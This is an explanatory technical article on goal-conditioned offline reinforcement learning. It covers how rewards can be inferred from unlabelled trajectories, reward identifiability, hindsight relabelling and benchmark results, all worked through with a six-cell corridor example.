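# Learning rewards from unlabelled trajectories for goal-conditioned offline reinforcement learning

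## The learning problem and the data available

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to make a series of decisions that collect as much reward as possible. The agent usually learns by acting, often in a simulator, observing the reward and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must instead learn from a fixed set of recorded transitions, with no further interaction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) motivates this setting with applications that involve patients, students or customers. Nobody has an accurate simulator of these people, and the early mistakes of an agent that practised on them would affect real people.

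Standard offline methods need a reward at every recorded step, but many recordings, called unlabelled trajectories, have none. For example, the log of a robot driving around a building holds positions and motor commands, but no measure of how well the robot was doing. The designer, the person who sets the task, usually also has some statement of the goal, such as a target state, an instruction or a few examples of success. Before offline learning can start, someone has to use the trajectories and the goal statement to produce a reward, or some other signal that leads the agent to the goal. The result may differ from the designer's objective, which is what the designer actually wants.

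### States, actions and values

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of six cells, numbered 1 to 6 from left to right, with a charger in cell 1 and a loading dock in cell 6. The state $s$ is the cell the robot is in, and the action $a$ is a move left or right. A transition is one step from state $s$, through action $a$, to the next state $s'$, and a trajectory is a sequence of transitions. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. For now, the robot earns a reward of 1 in the dock, where the episode ends, and 0 in every other cell.

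The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is 0.9 here, so a reward three steps away is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$ now. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how the discount affects behaviour in a similar corridor with five cells. At $\gamma = 0$, only the move into the goal has any value. At $\gamma = 1$, every move has the same value because the agent can always get to the goal later, so the agent can't use the values to choose a direction. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortest route has the highest value.

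The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ after that. Under the best policy for reaching the dock, the values of cells 6 down to 1 are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.656 and 0.590. (Some texts pay the reward on entering the goal. That divides every value before the goal by 0.9 and changes no decision.)

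An agent can compute these numbers without following any route to its end, because the value of a state depends only on the reward there and on the values one step further on. In words: take the reward here and add the discounted value of the best place the next move can lead to. In symbols, for any state before the goal,

$$V(s) \leftarrow R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

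where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. This update is the Bellman backup. Start with zeros everywhere. The first sweep over the corridor puts a 1 in the dock, the second puts 0.9 in cell 5, and by the sixth sweep the signal has reached cell 1. In general each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of $\gamma$.

### From a target state to a set of goals

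In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives a target state $g$ along with its current state $s$, so its policy is $\pi(a \mid s,g)$. The reward, $R(s,g) = \mathbb{1}(s = g)$, is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the offline version of the problem, sets the objective of reaching any state from any other in as few steps as possible. Its goals are full states, so the target for a robot in a maze includes the angle of every joint as well as the robot's position.

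People who give instructions rarely have one complete state in mind. Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Solve Contextual Goal-Oriented Problems with Offline Datasets?*, use the example of a truck operator who hears "Deliver goods to a warehouse in the Bay area". Any warehouse in the area will do, provided the truck can get there from where it stands. The instruction is the context $c$. All the states that count as success under it form the goal set $G_c$, which in this example also includes warehouses that this particular truck cannot reach. The reward generalises accordingly:

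$$R(s,c) = \mathbb{1}(s \in G_c),$$

that is, 1 if $s$ lies in the goal set of context $c$ and 0 otherwise. The goal-conditioned reward is the special case in which the context is itself the target state. Fan and colleagues call the general version the contextual goal-oriented problem. An episode starts with a state and a context, the context stays fixed throughout, and the episode ends when the agent enters $G_c$. (For the mathematics they add a fictitious zero-reward state in which the agent stays for ever after success.) Since the agent collects at most one reward of 1, the value of a state is the expectation of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps to the goal set, and a policy that never gets there scores 0.

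The problem is hard because rewards are rare and the agent does not know beforehand which states a context refers to. However, the context changes only the reward and not the dynamics, which makes the problem easier. The roads of the Bay Area are the same whatever the truck is carrying, so driving data recorded for one delivery are useful for all the others.

The corridor has two contexts. "Deliver to the dock" has the goal set {6}, and "return to the charger" has the goal set {1}. Moving left or right has the same effect in both.

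### Why offline learning needs pessimism and coverage

Suppose the robot's log holds three runs: 1-2-3-4, 4-5-6 and 5-4-3. Their seven transitions include a move right from each of cells 1 to 5, but a move left only from cells 4 and 5.

This log has no record of the robot moving left from cell 2. A table of values would be blank there, but a neural network returns a number for any input. Suppose it returns 0.95 under the dock context, where the true value is 0.9 × 0.590 = 0.531. The Bellman backup uses the maximum, so cell 2 gets a value of 0.95 instead of 0.656, and the next backup gives cell 1 a value of 0.855. An agent that could practise would try the move, end up at the charger and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot. The errors also tend to raise the values, because taking the maximum selects an unseen action whose estimate is too high and ignores one whose estimate is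 too low. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, give this overestimation as the reason most offline methods either keep the policy close to the recorded actions or lower the values of other actions.

Pessimism is the general name for assigning low value to whatever the data support poorly. Jiang and Xie explain it with a choice among slot machines. Machine A has paid 0.8 on average over a thousand pulls, and machine B paid 1 on its only pull. A player who compares averages chooses B on the strength of one lucky draw. The pessimistic player computes a lower confidence bound $R^-(a)$ for each machine, a figure that the true mean $R(a)$ very probably exceeds, and picks the machine $\hat a$ with the highest bound. If $a^*$ is the best machine, then $R(\hat a) \ge R^-(\hat a) \ge R^-(a^*)$, and so

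$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \le R(a^*) - R^-(a^*).$$

The loss is at most the uncertainty about the best machine. How little the player knows about the other machines no longer matters.

Coverage describes how well the data include the states and actions that a good policy would visit. Jiang and Xie measure it with a ratio. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted frequency with which policy $\pi$ visits a state-action pair, and $d^D(s,a)$ the frequency of that pair in the data. Then

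$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

The ratio $C_\pi$ is infinite if the policy $\pi$ makes a move that the data lack. The error bounds for the learned policy grow with $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of transitions. Without pessimism, $C$ is the largest $C_\pi$ over every policy the agent might consider, so the data must cover bad policies as well as good ones. With pessimism, $C$ is the $C_\pi$ of the policy one wants to match, so the data need to cover only that policy. This second requirement is far more plausible for most real logs, since nobody records every bad action a robot could take. Both bounds also assume that the set of candidate value functions is rich enough, in a technical sense.

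In the corridor, the log contains every move on the way from cell 1 to the dock, so the data cover the dock policy. They don't cover the charger policy, because the log has no leftward move from cell 3. A pessimistic learner therefore gives the charger task a value of 0 from cells 2 to 6, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change that. A less pessimistic learner might generalise from the leftward moves at cells 5 and 4 and head for the charger. This generalisation would be correct in this corridor but wrong if a one-way door between cells 2 and 3 blocked leftward moves, and the log would be the same in both cases.

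### Implicit Q-learning

Most of the experiments on learned rewards rest on one offline algorithm, the implicit Q-learning (IQL) of Kostrikov and colleagues. Fan and colleagues, for instance, run every method they compare on top of it. IQL avoids overestimation by never asking for the value of an action outside the data. It fits a state value $V$ to the Q-values of the recorded actions with a lopsided squared error,

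$$L_2^\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which for $\tau$ above 0.5 penalises $V$ more for lying below a good action than for lying above a bad one. The minimiser is called an expectile. At $\tau = 0.5$ it is the plain average over recorded actions, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the best recorded action. A second, ordinary regression moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, and the two steps alternate. Averaging over next states in the second step keeps a lucky transition from passing for a good action. At the end IQL trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, each with weight $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a) - V(s)))$, so that actions better than the state's value count for more.

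In the corridor, the log contains moves both left and right from cells 4 and 5. With two equally frequent actions, the expectile is $\tau$ times the better Q-value plus $(1-\tau)$ times the worse. Solving the resulting equations for the dock context gives cell 1 a value of 0.376 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.565 at $\tau = 0.9$, compared with the true optimum of 0.590. Raising $\tau$ further brings the value closer to the optimum, but Kostrikov and colleagues note that it also makes the optimisation harder, so they treat $\tau$ as a setting to tune.

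### Stitching

The log has no run from cell 1 to the dock. The run that starts in cell 1 stops at cell 4, and the run that reaches cell 6 starts at cell 4. To deliver from cell 1, the robot must follow the first run to cell 4 and then continue along the second. Stitching means combining parts of different trajectories in this way into a route that no single trajectory contains.

Bellman backups stitch trajectories together without any extra mechanism. The run 4-5-6 gives cell 4 a value of 0.81, and the backup for cell 3 uses that value even though the move from 3 to 4 comes from another run. Methods that treat each trajectory as a unit cannot do this. One classical method evaluates a new policy from old data by reweighting whole trajectories by how much likelier the new policy is to produce them. Jiang and Xie show that the error bound for this method can grow exponentially with trajectory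 length, and the corridor data contain no complete delivery from cell 1 to reweight.

Sequence models have a related difficulty. A Decision Transformer learns to predict the next action from the past and a target return. Under the dock context, the run 1-2-3-4 has a return of 0, so the model has no recorded example of a positive return from cell 1. *DaCe-DT* (2026), a paper on learning many tasks offline, describes the same problem where two runs meet, because switching to the better continuation requires conditioning on a return that rarely appears in the data.

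The gap is clear on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze and the data for the larger mazes contain few or no near-optimal runs. In 2021, Kostrikov and colleagues reported a score of 71.2 for IQL on one medium maze. Plain imitation and the Decision Transformer both scored 0.0, and a method that improves only once on the recorded behaviour scored 0.3. Conservative Q-learning, which repeats the Bellman backup and holds down the values of unseen actions, scored 61.2, so the gain comes more from repeated backups than from IQL in particular. On the largest mazes, IQL scored only 39.6 and 47.5. A plot in *QHyer* (2026) also shows IQL doing better than the Decision Transformer on a single medium maze. IQL joins segments from different regions and reaches the goal, while the Decision Transformer heads towards the wrong corner.

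Park and colleagues point out that goal-reaching requires stitching even when every recorded run is expert, because experts do not demonstrate every pairing of start and goal. They call this goal stitching. The corridor is an example, since each of its three runs is already the shortest path between its own endpoints.

### Four kinds of data

The 2021 AntMaze scores all come from agents that had the benchmark's true reward, called the oracle reward, for every transition. Without this reward, what an agent can learn depends on what comes with the trajectories, and there are four common situations.

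If the data contains only trajectories, the designer has the three corridor runs and no information about docks or chargers. OGBench uses this setting. The agent can still learn to reach states, for example by hindsight relabelling, which treats a state reached in a run as if it had been the goal. Someone must then give the agent a target state when it acts.

A designer may also have demonstrations, rankings or video. For example, a person might drive the robot from cell 3 to the dock, say that the run 4-5-6 was better than 5-4-3, or film another robot making a delivery. These are indirect evidence of what the designer wants, so the reward has to be inferred from them. Video also usually lacks the actions that produced the states it shows.

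In a third case, some transitions carry reward labels. Somebody has labelled part of the log, marking arrival at cell 6 with a 1 and other moves with a 0, and the agent must infer the remaining labels. The labels include both successes and failures, and training a model to tell the two apart requires examples of each.

In the last situation, which Fan and colleagues study, the trajectories come with context-goal pairs. Each pair consists of a context and one example of a state in its goal set, such as ("deliver to the dock", 6). In their notation, the designer has a dynamics dataset of transitions $(s,a,s')$ and a separate dataset of pairs $(c,s)$ with $s \in G_c$. The two datasets can come from different sources, such as undirected robot play and a collection of instructions, or car trajectories and a list of landmarks. Demonstrations that come with instructions can also be converted into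 this form by keeping the transitions and taking the end of each demonstration as a goal example. Context-goal pairs are often easier to collect than expert runs, but they contain only successes, so the agent has no example showing that cell 4 is not a dock. A goal example also need not match any state in the log, so the designer cannot simply look up the matching transitions and give them a reward of 1. Fan and colleagues avoid both problems by adding artificial transitions that start from the goal examples.

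## What trajectories can and cannot reveal about the goal

The three runs in the corridor log (1-2-3-4, 4-5-6 and 5-4-3) can help someone work out whether the task was "deliver to the dock" or "return to the charger" only if the robot was trying to get somewhere. On that assumption, the log seems to favour the dock, because one run ends there and none ends at the charger. But if a technician was only testing the motors, the runs would look the same under either task.

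The probability of a run shows where a goal could affect the data. If a behaviour policy $\pi_D$ chose the recorded actions, then

$$P(\text{run}) = P(s_0)\prod_t \pi_D(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t).$$

The reward does not appear in this formula. The factors $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)$ are the dynamics, which are the same for both tasks, and more runs improve the estimate of them. The goal can affect the data only through $\pi_D$, and only if whoever chose the actions was pursuing it. Without an assumption that links $\pi_D$ to the reward, the log is equally probable under "dock" and "charger", however many runs it contains.

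Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound with the same split. They consider $N_0$ transitions with reward labels and $N_1$ without, in problems where rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. For their method, which predicts the missing rewards cautiously, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

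$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{N_0C_0 + N_1C_1}} + \frac{B}{\sqrt{N_0C_0}}.$$

$C_0$ and $C_1$ measure the coverage of the two datasets (here a larger number means better coverage), and $A$ and $B$ depend mainly on the problem size and the discount. Unlabelled data shrink the first term. The second term is the reward bias, the loss from wrong reward labels, and only labelled data shrink it.

### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

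Now suppose that the robot was pursuing a goal, and pursuing it perfectly. Inferring a reward from such behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Let $a_1$ be the demonstrator's action in each state, $P_a$ the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $R$ the list of state rewards. The policy is optimal exactly when

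$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the list of state values under the demonstrator's policy. The condition therefore requires the demonstrator's move to lead to at least as much value as any other move. If the reward is a constant $c$, every state has the value $c/(1-\gamma)$, the left side is zero, and the condition holds for any policy. In a corridor where episodes never end, a reward of 1 in every cell gives every route a value of 10, so the robot could walk to the dock, walk to the charger or shuttle between two cells, and all three would be optimal. (If arrival at the dock ends the episode, a constant reward of 1 favours delay and a constant reward of −1 favours haste. Only a constant zero is still neutral.)

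Ng and Russell avoid these degenerate answers by picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That rule is sensible, but it comes from the method, not the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) shows that constant rewards still fit when there are several imperfect demonstrators, and that a solver may return one of these rewards depending on how it breaks ties. Its remedies use outside information, such as how much better one demonstrator is than another, or a policy known to be bad.

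A demonstrator who makes mistakes is in one way more informative than a perfect one, because costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a demonstrator who takes action $a$ with probability $\exp((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ sets the amount of noise and the values include a bonus for acting randomly. Even if the observer knows this policy $\bar\pi$ and the dynamics exactly, one number per state stays free. For any function $v$ of the state, the reward

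$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \bar\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces the policy $\bar\pi$ and has $v$ as its value function. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. Six cells with two actions have twelve rewards, the policy supplies six independent probabilities, and six numbers are left over.

This freedom is enough to make the charger the goal instead of the dock. Suppose the robot moves right with probability 0.9 in every cell, episodes never end, and $\lambda = 1$. Let $v$ be highest at the charger, with values 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on from left to right. The formula then gives a reward of about 0.05 for a step right from cell 3 and −2.30 for a step left. Under this reward, the charger is the best place to be, but the robot usually moves away from it because steps towards it are penalised so heavily. This is an odd explanation of the robot's behaviour,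 but it fits that behaviour exactly.

Cao and colleagues also prove that the reward becomes identifiable, up to a constant, if the observer sees agents pursue the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. In contextual goal-reaching data, the environment stays the same and the reward changes with the context, so recording more tasks in one building does not provide the variation that the proof needs.

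Restricting the rewards under consideration also narrows the choice. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, assumes that the reward is sparse or has a simple matrix structure. Goal-reaching allows a stronger restriction, that the reward is 1 in a single unknown cell and 0 elsewhere. This rules out a penalty for moving left, so a competent robot that moves right from every cell must be heading for the dock.

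### What other kinds of data leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data from a range of sources. The data often can't reveal potential-based shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for some function $\Phi$ of the state and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Another change that often can't be detected moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

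| Data source | Rewards that produce the same data |
|---|---|
| Policy of a demonstrator who uses every optimal action | All rewards with the same optimal actions |
| Policy of a noisy demonstrator of the kind above | Rewards that differ by shaping, or by moving reward between outcomes |
| Exact returns of complete episodes | Rewards that differ by shaping with $\Phi = 0$ at the start, or on transitions the agent cannot reach |
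| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards that differ only on impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | At least all positive multiples of the reward, and in some environments many other changes that preserve order |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the error rate indicates how much better one fragment is than the other. In the standard model, if a labeller prefers one fragment to another in 73% of repeated trials, the fragments' returns differ by 1. A labeller who never errs reveals only which fragment is better. This advantage of noisy comparisons depends on people making errors exactly as the model assumes, and on asking about the same pair many times.

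Recorded runs narrow down the reward less than a complete policy does, because the demonstrator may never visit some states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of this result for continuous states and actions. In the corridor, suppose an expert always starts in cell 3 and walks to the dock, and that reaching the charger would also end the episode, with some reward $x$. From cell 3, the dock is worth 0.729 and the charger 0.81$x$, so any $x$ below 0.9 produces the same demonstrations. But if $x = 0.8$, a robot that starts in cell 2 should turn left, since the charger is worth 0.72 from there and the dock only 0.656. The demonstrations would be the same with $x = 0$, so they cannot be used to tell which reward is correct.

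Skalse and colleagues show that, despite this ambiguity, most of these sources determine the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are random. They can show that the dock is better than the charger, but not whether a 50% chance of reaching the dock is better than reaching the charger for certain.

The guarantee also no longer holds if the environment changes. In the original corridor, moving right from cell 3 always leads to cell 4, so the data do not constrain the reward for trying that move and staying in cell 3. If someone later shuts a door between the two cells, that arbitrary reward affects what the robot does.

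The guarantee also requires a correct model of the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual models are much simpler than people. Most assume, for example, that people discount the future exponentially, while behavioural research suggests a different curve. The model could be learned from the same data, but Skalse and Abate cite earlier proofs that learning it jointly with the reward, with a preference for simple explanations, always admits degenerate solutions. In the corridor, a robot that always moves right could be competently heading for the dock, or it could be trying to reach the charger and picking the worst move every time.

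### Assumptions that link the data to a goal

Every method in the following sections therefore adds an assumption to the trajectories. Four are common, and they supply quite different things.

Hindsight relabelling treats every state the robot reached as a possible goal. The run 1-2-3-4 then counts as a success at reaching cell 4, and its first two steps count as a success at reaching cell 3. This produces many correct labels without manual annotation, but no evidence about which goal the designer wants. It also produces no example of reaching the charger in cell 1, because that cell appears in the log only as a starting point.

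Methods that infer a goal from demonstrations assume that the demonstrator was competent, so each action is evidence about the goal. If the robot took the shortest route to a single goal cell in each run, the goal of the run 1-2-3-4 could be cell 4, 5 or 6, and the goal of the run 5-4-3 could be cell 1, 2 or 3. No cell is on both lists, so either the runs had different goals or the robot was not competent. The assumption can help only after someone has chosen which runs count as demonstrations of the task.

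Methods that learn from video often assume that later frames are closer to success. They need no record of the actions, and they get a signal at every step rather than only at the end. But the corridor runs again give conflicting signals, because cell 4 comes after cell 3 in one run and before it in another. The assumption works for recordings of successful attempts at one task, but fails when the demonstrator wanders, overshoots or keeps filming after the task is done.

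Reward prediction and methods that use context-goal pairs assume that the labelled examples are correct. These examples are the most direct evidence of the four, since a label such as ("deliver to the dock", 6) comes from someone who knows the task. But they cover only some states, so the method must generalise to the rest. A wrong label can also do a lot of damage. If someone marks cell 4 as a dock, every delivery from the left will stop there.

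### Three grades of capturing the goal

Whether a learned reward "captures the intended goal" depends on what one requires of it. Three requirements are useful, and they can come apart:

- Correct labels: the reward gives the right number to every state, including states that the log does not contain.
- Correct ranking: for any two policies, the one with the higher expected return under the learned reward is the one that the designer would prefer.
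- Acceptable result: this particular algorithm, run with the reward on this particular dataset, produces a policy that the designer accepts.

Correct labels imply a correct ranking of policies if the designer cares only about reaching the goal set quickly. A designer who also cares whether the robot knocks things over on the way could agree with every label and still reject the ranking. A ranking can also be correct when the labels are wrong. For example, giving a reward of 2 in the dock instead of 1 doesn't change how any two policies compare. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ by shaping, positive rescaling and moving reward between the outcomes of an action.

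A learned reward can have the right best policy and still rank other policies wrongly. Suppose the learned reward is 1 in the dock, where the episode ends, and 0.05 for each step spent at the charger. Going straight to the dock is still the best policy from every cell. But starting in cell 1, a robot that stays at the charger forever collects 0.5, while one that shuttles in the middle of the corridor and delivers after 21 steps collects about 0.16. The designer would rank these two the other way round. Skalse and colleagues recommend preserving the whole ranking because practical algorithms often fail to find the best policy. Offline agents have the added problem that their data may not cover the best policy.

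A small average error in the labels does not guarantee a correct ranking of policies either. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 in the dock are close, but the first makes delivery the best outcome and the second makes it the worst, whereas rewards of 1 and 100 rank every policy identically. Skalse and Abate propose removing the differences that don't affect the ranking before measuring the distance between two rewards. They prove that the worst-case loss from optimising one reward in place of the other is low if and only if this distance is small.

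A learned policy can be acceptable even if the reward's labels and ranking are wrong. Suppose the log contains only complete runs from cell 1 to cell 6, and the learned reward is −1 in the dock and 0 elsewhere. The label for the dock is wrong, and the reward ranks delivery below every alternative. But a pessimistic learner that uses only recorded actions has only one move in each cell, so it goes right and delivers. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found good policies from wrong rewards on many benchmark datasets. This success depends on the combination of reward, algorithm and data. With the original three runs, the same reward and learner produce a robot that shuttles between cells 3 and 4 and never delivers.

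Correct labels can also fail to produce an acceptable result. Together, the three runs visit all six cells, so a designer could label the whole corridor correctly for the charger task, with 1 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere. But labels do not add the leftward moves missing from the log, so a pessimistic learner still finds no route to the charger. Li and colleagues similarly warn that even the right reward will not produce the right behaviour if the data is biased against the user's intention.

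Labels that are correct only on the recorded states can also mislead a learner. Suppose the log contains just 4-5-6 and 5-4-3, and a neural network learns the dock reward perfectly on cells 3 to 6 but returns 2 for cell 2, which is not in the log. Checking the labels on the recorded cells would not reveal this error. A strictly pessimistic learner would be safe, because no recorded move leads to cell 2. But a learner that generalises from the leftward moves at cells 5 and 4 would value the trip from cell 4 to cell 2 at 1.62 and the trip to the dock at 0.81, so it would move away from the dock.

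## Treating reached states as goals

Hindsight relabelling trains the agent to reach the states that appear in the log, and the designer chooses a target state after training. If the designer has only an instruction, a person or a goal-prediction model must first turn it into a target state.

### How relabelling works

The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Draw a transition $(s,a,s')$ from the log.
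2. Choose a goal $g$. It can be $s$ itself, a state that the same run reached later, or a state from anywhere in the log.
3. Compare $s$ with $g$, and set the reward to 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Many implementations use 0 and −1 instead.
4. Pass the transition, the goal and the reward to an offline learner such as IQL, whose value function and policy take $g$ as an extra input.

The two reward conventions rank policies in the same order if reaching the goal ends the episode. If the robot needs $T$ steps, the first gives a return of $\gamma^T$ and the second gives $-(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, which increases with $\gamma^T$. For the trip from cell 1 to the dock, the returns are 0.590 and −4.10.

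The choice of goal in step 2 matters more, because it determines whether the learner can stitch runs together. If the learner only uses goals from later in the same run, the corridor log (1-2-3-4, 4-5-6 and 5-4-3) gives twelve combinations of a move and a goal. The dock is the goal in only two of them, which pair it with the moves from 4 to 5 and from 5 to 6. A table of values would then have no entry for reaching the dock from cells 1, 2 or 3. If goals can come from anywhere in the log, the move from 3 to 4 will at some point be paired with the dock. The Bellman backup can then stitch the runs together as before, so cells 1, 2 and 3 also get values for reaching the dock.

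Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, trace two ways of choosing goals to earlier methods. Hindsight Experience Replay (2017) uses states the agent visited as goals, so nearly all of its examples are successes, which biases the training data. The Actionable Model (2021) draws goals from the whole dataset, which produces far more examples, but many of them are failures.

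Random goals can also mislead the learner when it extracts a policy. Most offline learners keep the policy close to the recorded actions, and random sampling can assign the dock as the goal for a recorded move left from cell 4. Imitating that move then steers the policy away from the dock, even though the dock is reachable from cell 4.

OGBench therefore chooses goals differently for the value function and the policy. For the value function, Park and colleagues set the goal to the current state in 20% of samples, a later state of the same run in 50%, and a random state in 30%. For the policy, they normally use only later states of the same run, and add random goals only on datasets of short runs or random exploration.

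### What the main learners estimate

Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC) estimates which action the recorded robot took in $s$ on runs that later reached $g$. At cell 4, with the dock as the goal, that action is to move right. GCBC does not distinguish short routes from long ones, so it would count the initial move left in a run that went 4-3-4-5-6 as a way of reaching the dock.

Goal-conditioned IQL (GCIQL) estimates the value of the best route the recorded transitions allow. A simpler variant, GCIVL, has no Q-function and fits $V(s,g)$ directly to $r + \gamma V(s',g)$ with IQL's asymmetric loss.

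Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) estimates how likely the recorded behaviour was to visit $g$ after taking $a$ in $s$, with later visits counting for less. It trains a classifier to distinguish states that came later in the same run from random states. The ideal classifier's score is

$$f(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)},$$

where $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the discounted frequency of $g$ after that action and $p(g)$ is its frequency in the whole log. The policy then favours actions with high scores. Since the scores describe what the recorded robot did, this improves on its behaviour only once. No corridor run visits cell 1 and then the dock, so CRL can connect the two only if its neural network generalises.

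Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL) estimates $d(s,g)$, the number of steps on the shortest route from $s$ to $g$. Its network always satisfies the triangle inequality, $d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$. Training pushes random pairs of states as far apart as possible while keeping the two ends of each recorded transition about 1 apart. In the corridor, the distance from cell 1 to cell 6 ends up at 5 because five recorded moves connect them, even though the moves come from different runs. Nothing limits the distance from cell 3 to cell 1, so it keeps growing.

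Hierarchical IQL (HIQL) trains the same kind of value function as GCIVL but extracts two policies from it. The high-level policy chooses a state to aim for, 25 steps ahead in most mazes, and the low-level policy chooses the actions that lead there.

### Results on OGBench

Park and colleagues tested these six learners on simulated navigation, manipulation and drawing. Each score below is the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over five test goals and eight training runs.

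| Task | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, giant maze | 1 | 0 | 0 | 68 | 27 | 46 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, long runs | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, short runs | 3 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, long runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 65 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze with teleporters | 26 | 39 | 35 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
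| Robot arm, two cubes | 1 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Robot arm, 3×3 button puzzle | 2 | 6 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

HIQL does best in most of the mazes, while GCIQL does best at manipulation. GCIQL solves the button puzzle, where pressing a button also flips its neighbours.

The second and third rows show results for the same maze with different data. In the short-run dataset, each run crosses at most four maze cells, so the learner may have to join as many as eight runs. CRL's score drops from 83 to 11, while HIQL's drops only from 91 to 67. Park and colleagues conclude that learners that estimate the best possible value stitch better than CRL, which estimates the value of the recorded behaviour. But estimating the best possible value is evidently not enough, since GCIQL and QRL also do this and score only 7 and 18 on the short runs.

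The choice of goals in a benchmark can change which learner scores higher. On two older datasets for the large maze, which test a single start and goal, GCIQL beats QRL 64 to 37 and 55 to 38. On OGBench, which tests five goals, QRL wins 75 to 34. The datasets also differ, so the number of goals may not explain the whole reversal.

The data must also contain enough different states to serve as goals. Park and colleagues trained GCIQL on recordings of an expert arm moving a single cube. It succeeded 99% of the time when the arm's actions included the right amount of noise, but only 6% of the time when they included none. A perfect expert visits few states, and relabelling can only use the states in the log.

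### Rare and distant rewards

In a continuous state space, two recorded states almost never match exactly. Nearly all the successes in OGBench's value training therefore come from the 20% of samples whose goal is the current state. These samples train the value function to assign a high value to being at the goal, but the value of every other state depends on a chain of backups.

Zhang (2026), in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, calculates how weak the signal becomes along that chain. Consider two ways of continuing from step $t$, neither of which can reach the goal before step $T$. If they reach it at $T$ with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, their values differ by

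$$\gamma^{T-t}(p_1 - p_2).$$

The longest tasks for the four-legged robot take about 1,000 steps. If being at the goal is worth 1, the discount of 0.995 that OGBench uses for the giant maze leaves a difference of only 0.0067 at the start between the value of certain success and that of certain failure. The errors in a neural network's value estimates can easily be larger than that.

Zhang's remedy, RSIQL, gives the agent credit for progress along the way. It starts from a reward of −1 per step and first trains a separate value function $\bar V$ with the GCIVL loss. For each sampled transition, it then looks at the state $k$ steps later in the same run. If

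$$\bar V(s_{t+k},g) - \bar V(s_t,g) > \delta\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}),$$

it raises the transition's reward from −1 to 0. Ordinary IQL then learns from the modified rewards. In the corridor, with $k = 2$ and $\delta = 0.6$, going from cell 1 to cell 3 raises the value for the dock from −4.10 to −2.71. The increase of 1.39 exceeds the threshold of 1.14, so the first move costs nothing. The run 5-4-3 leads away from the dock, so its first move still costs 1.

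RSIQL's gains depend on choosing the right transitions to modify. Zhang compared four versions, all trained with the same procedure, on two mazes and a kitchen task. Plain GCIQL averaged 38.8, as did a version that modified as many transitions as RSIQL but chose them at random. Modifying every transition that had a state $k$ steps later gave 41.9, while RSIQL reached 72.6.

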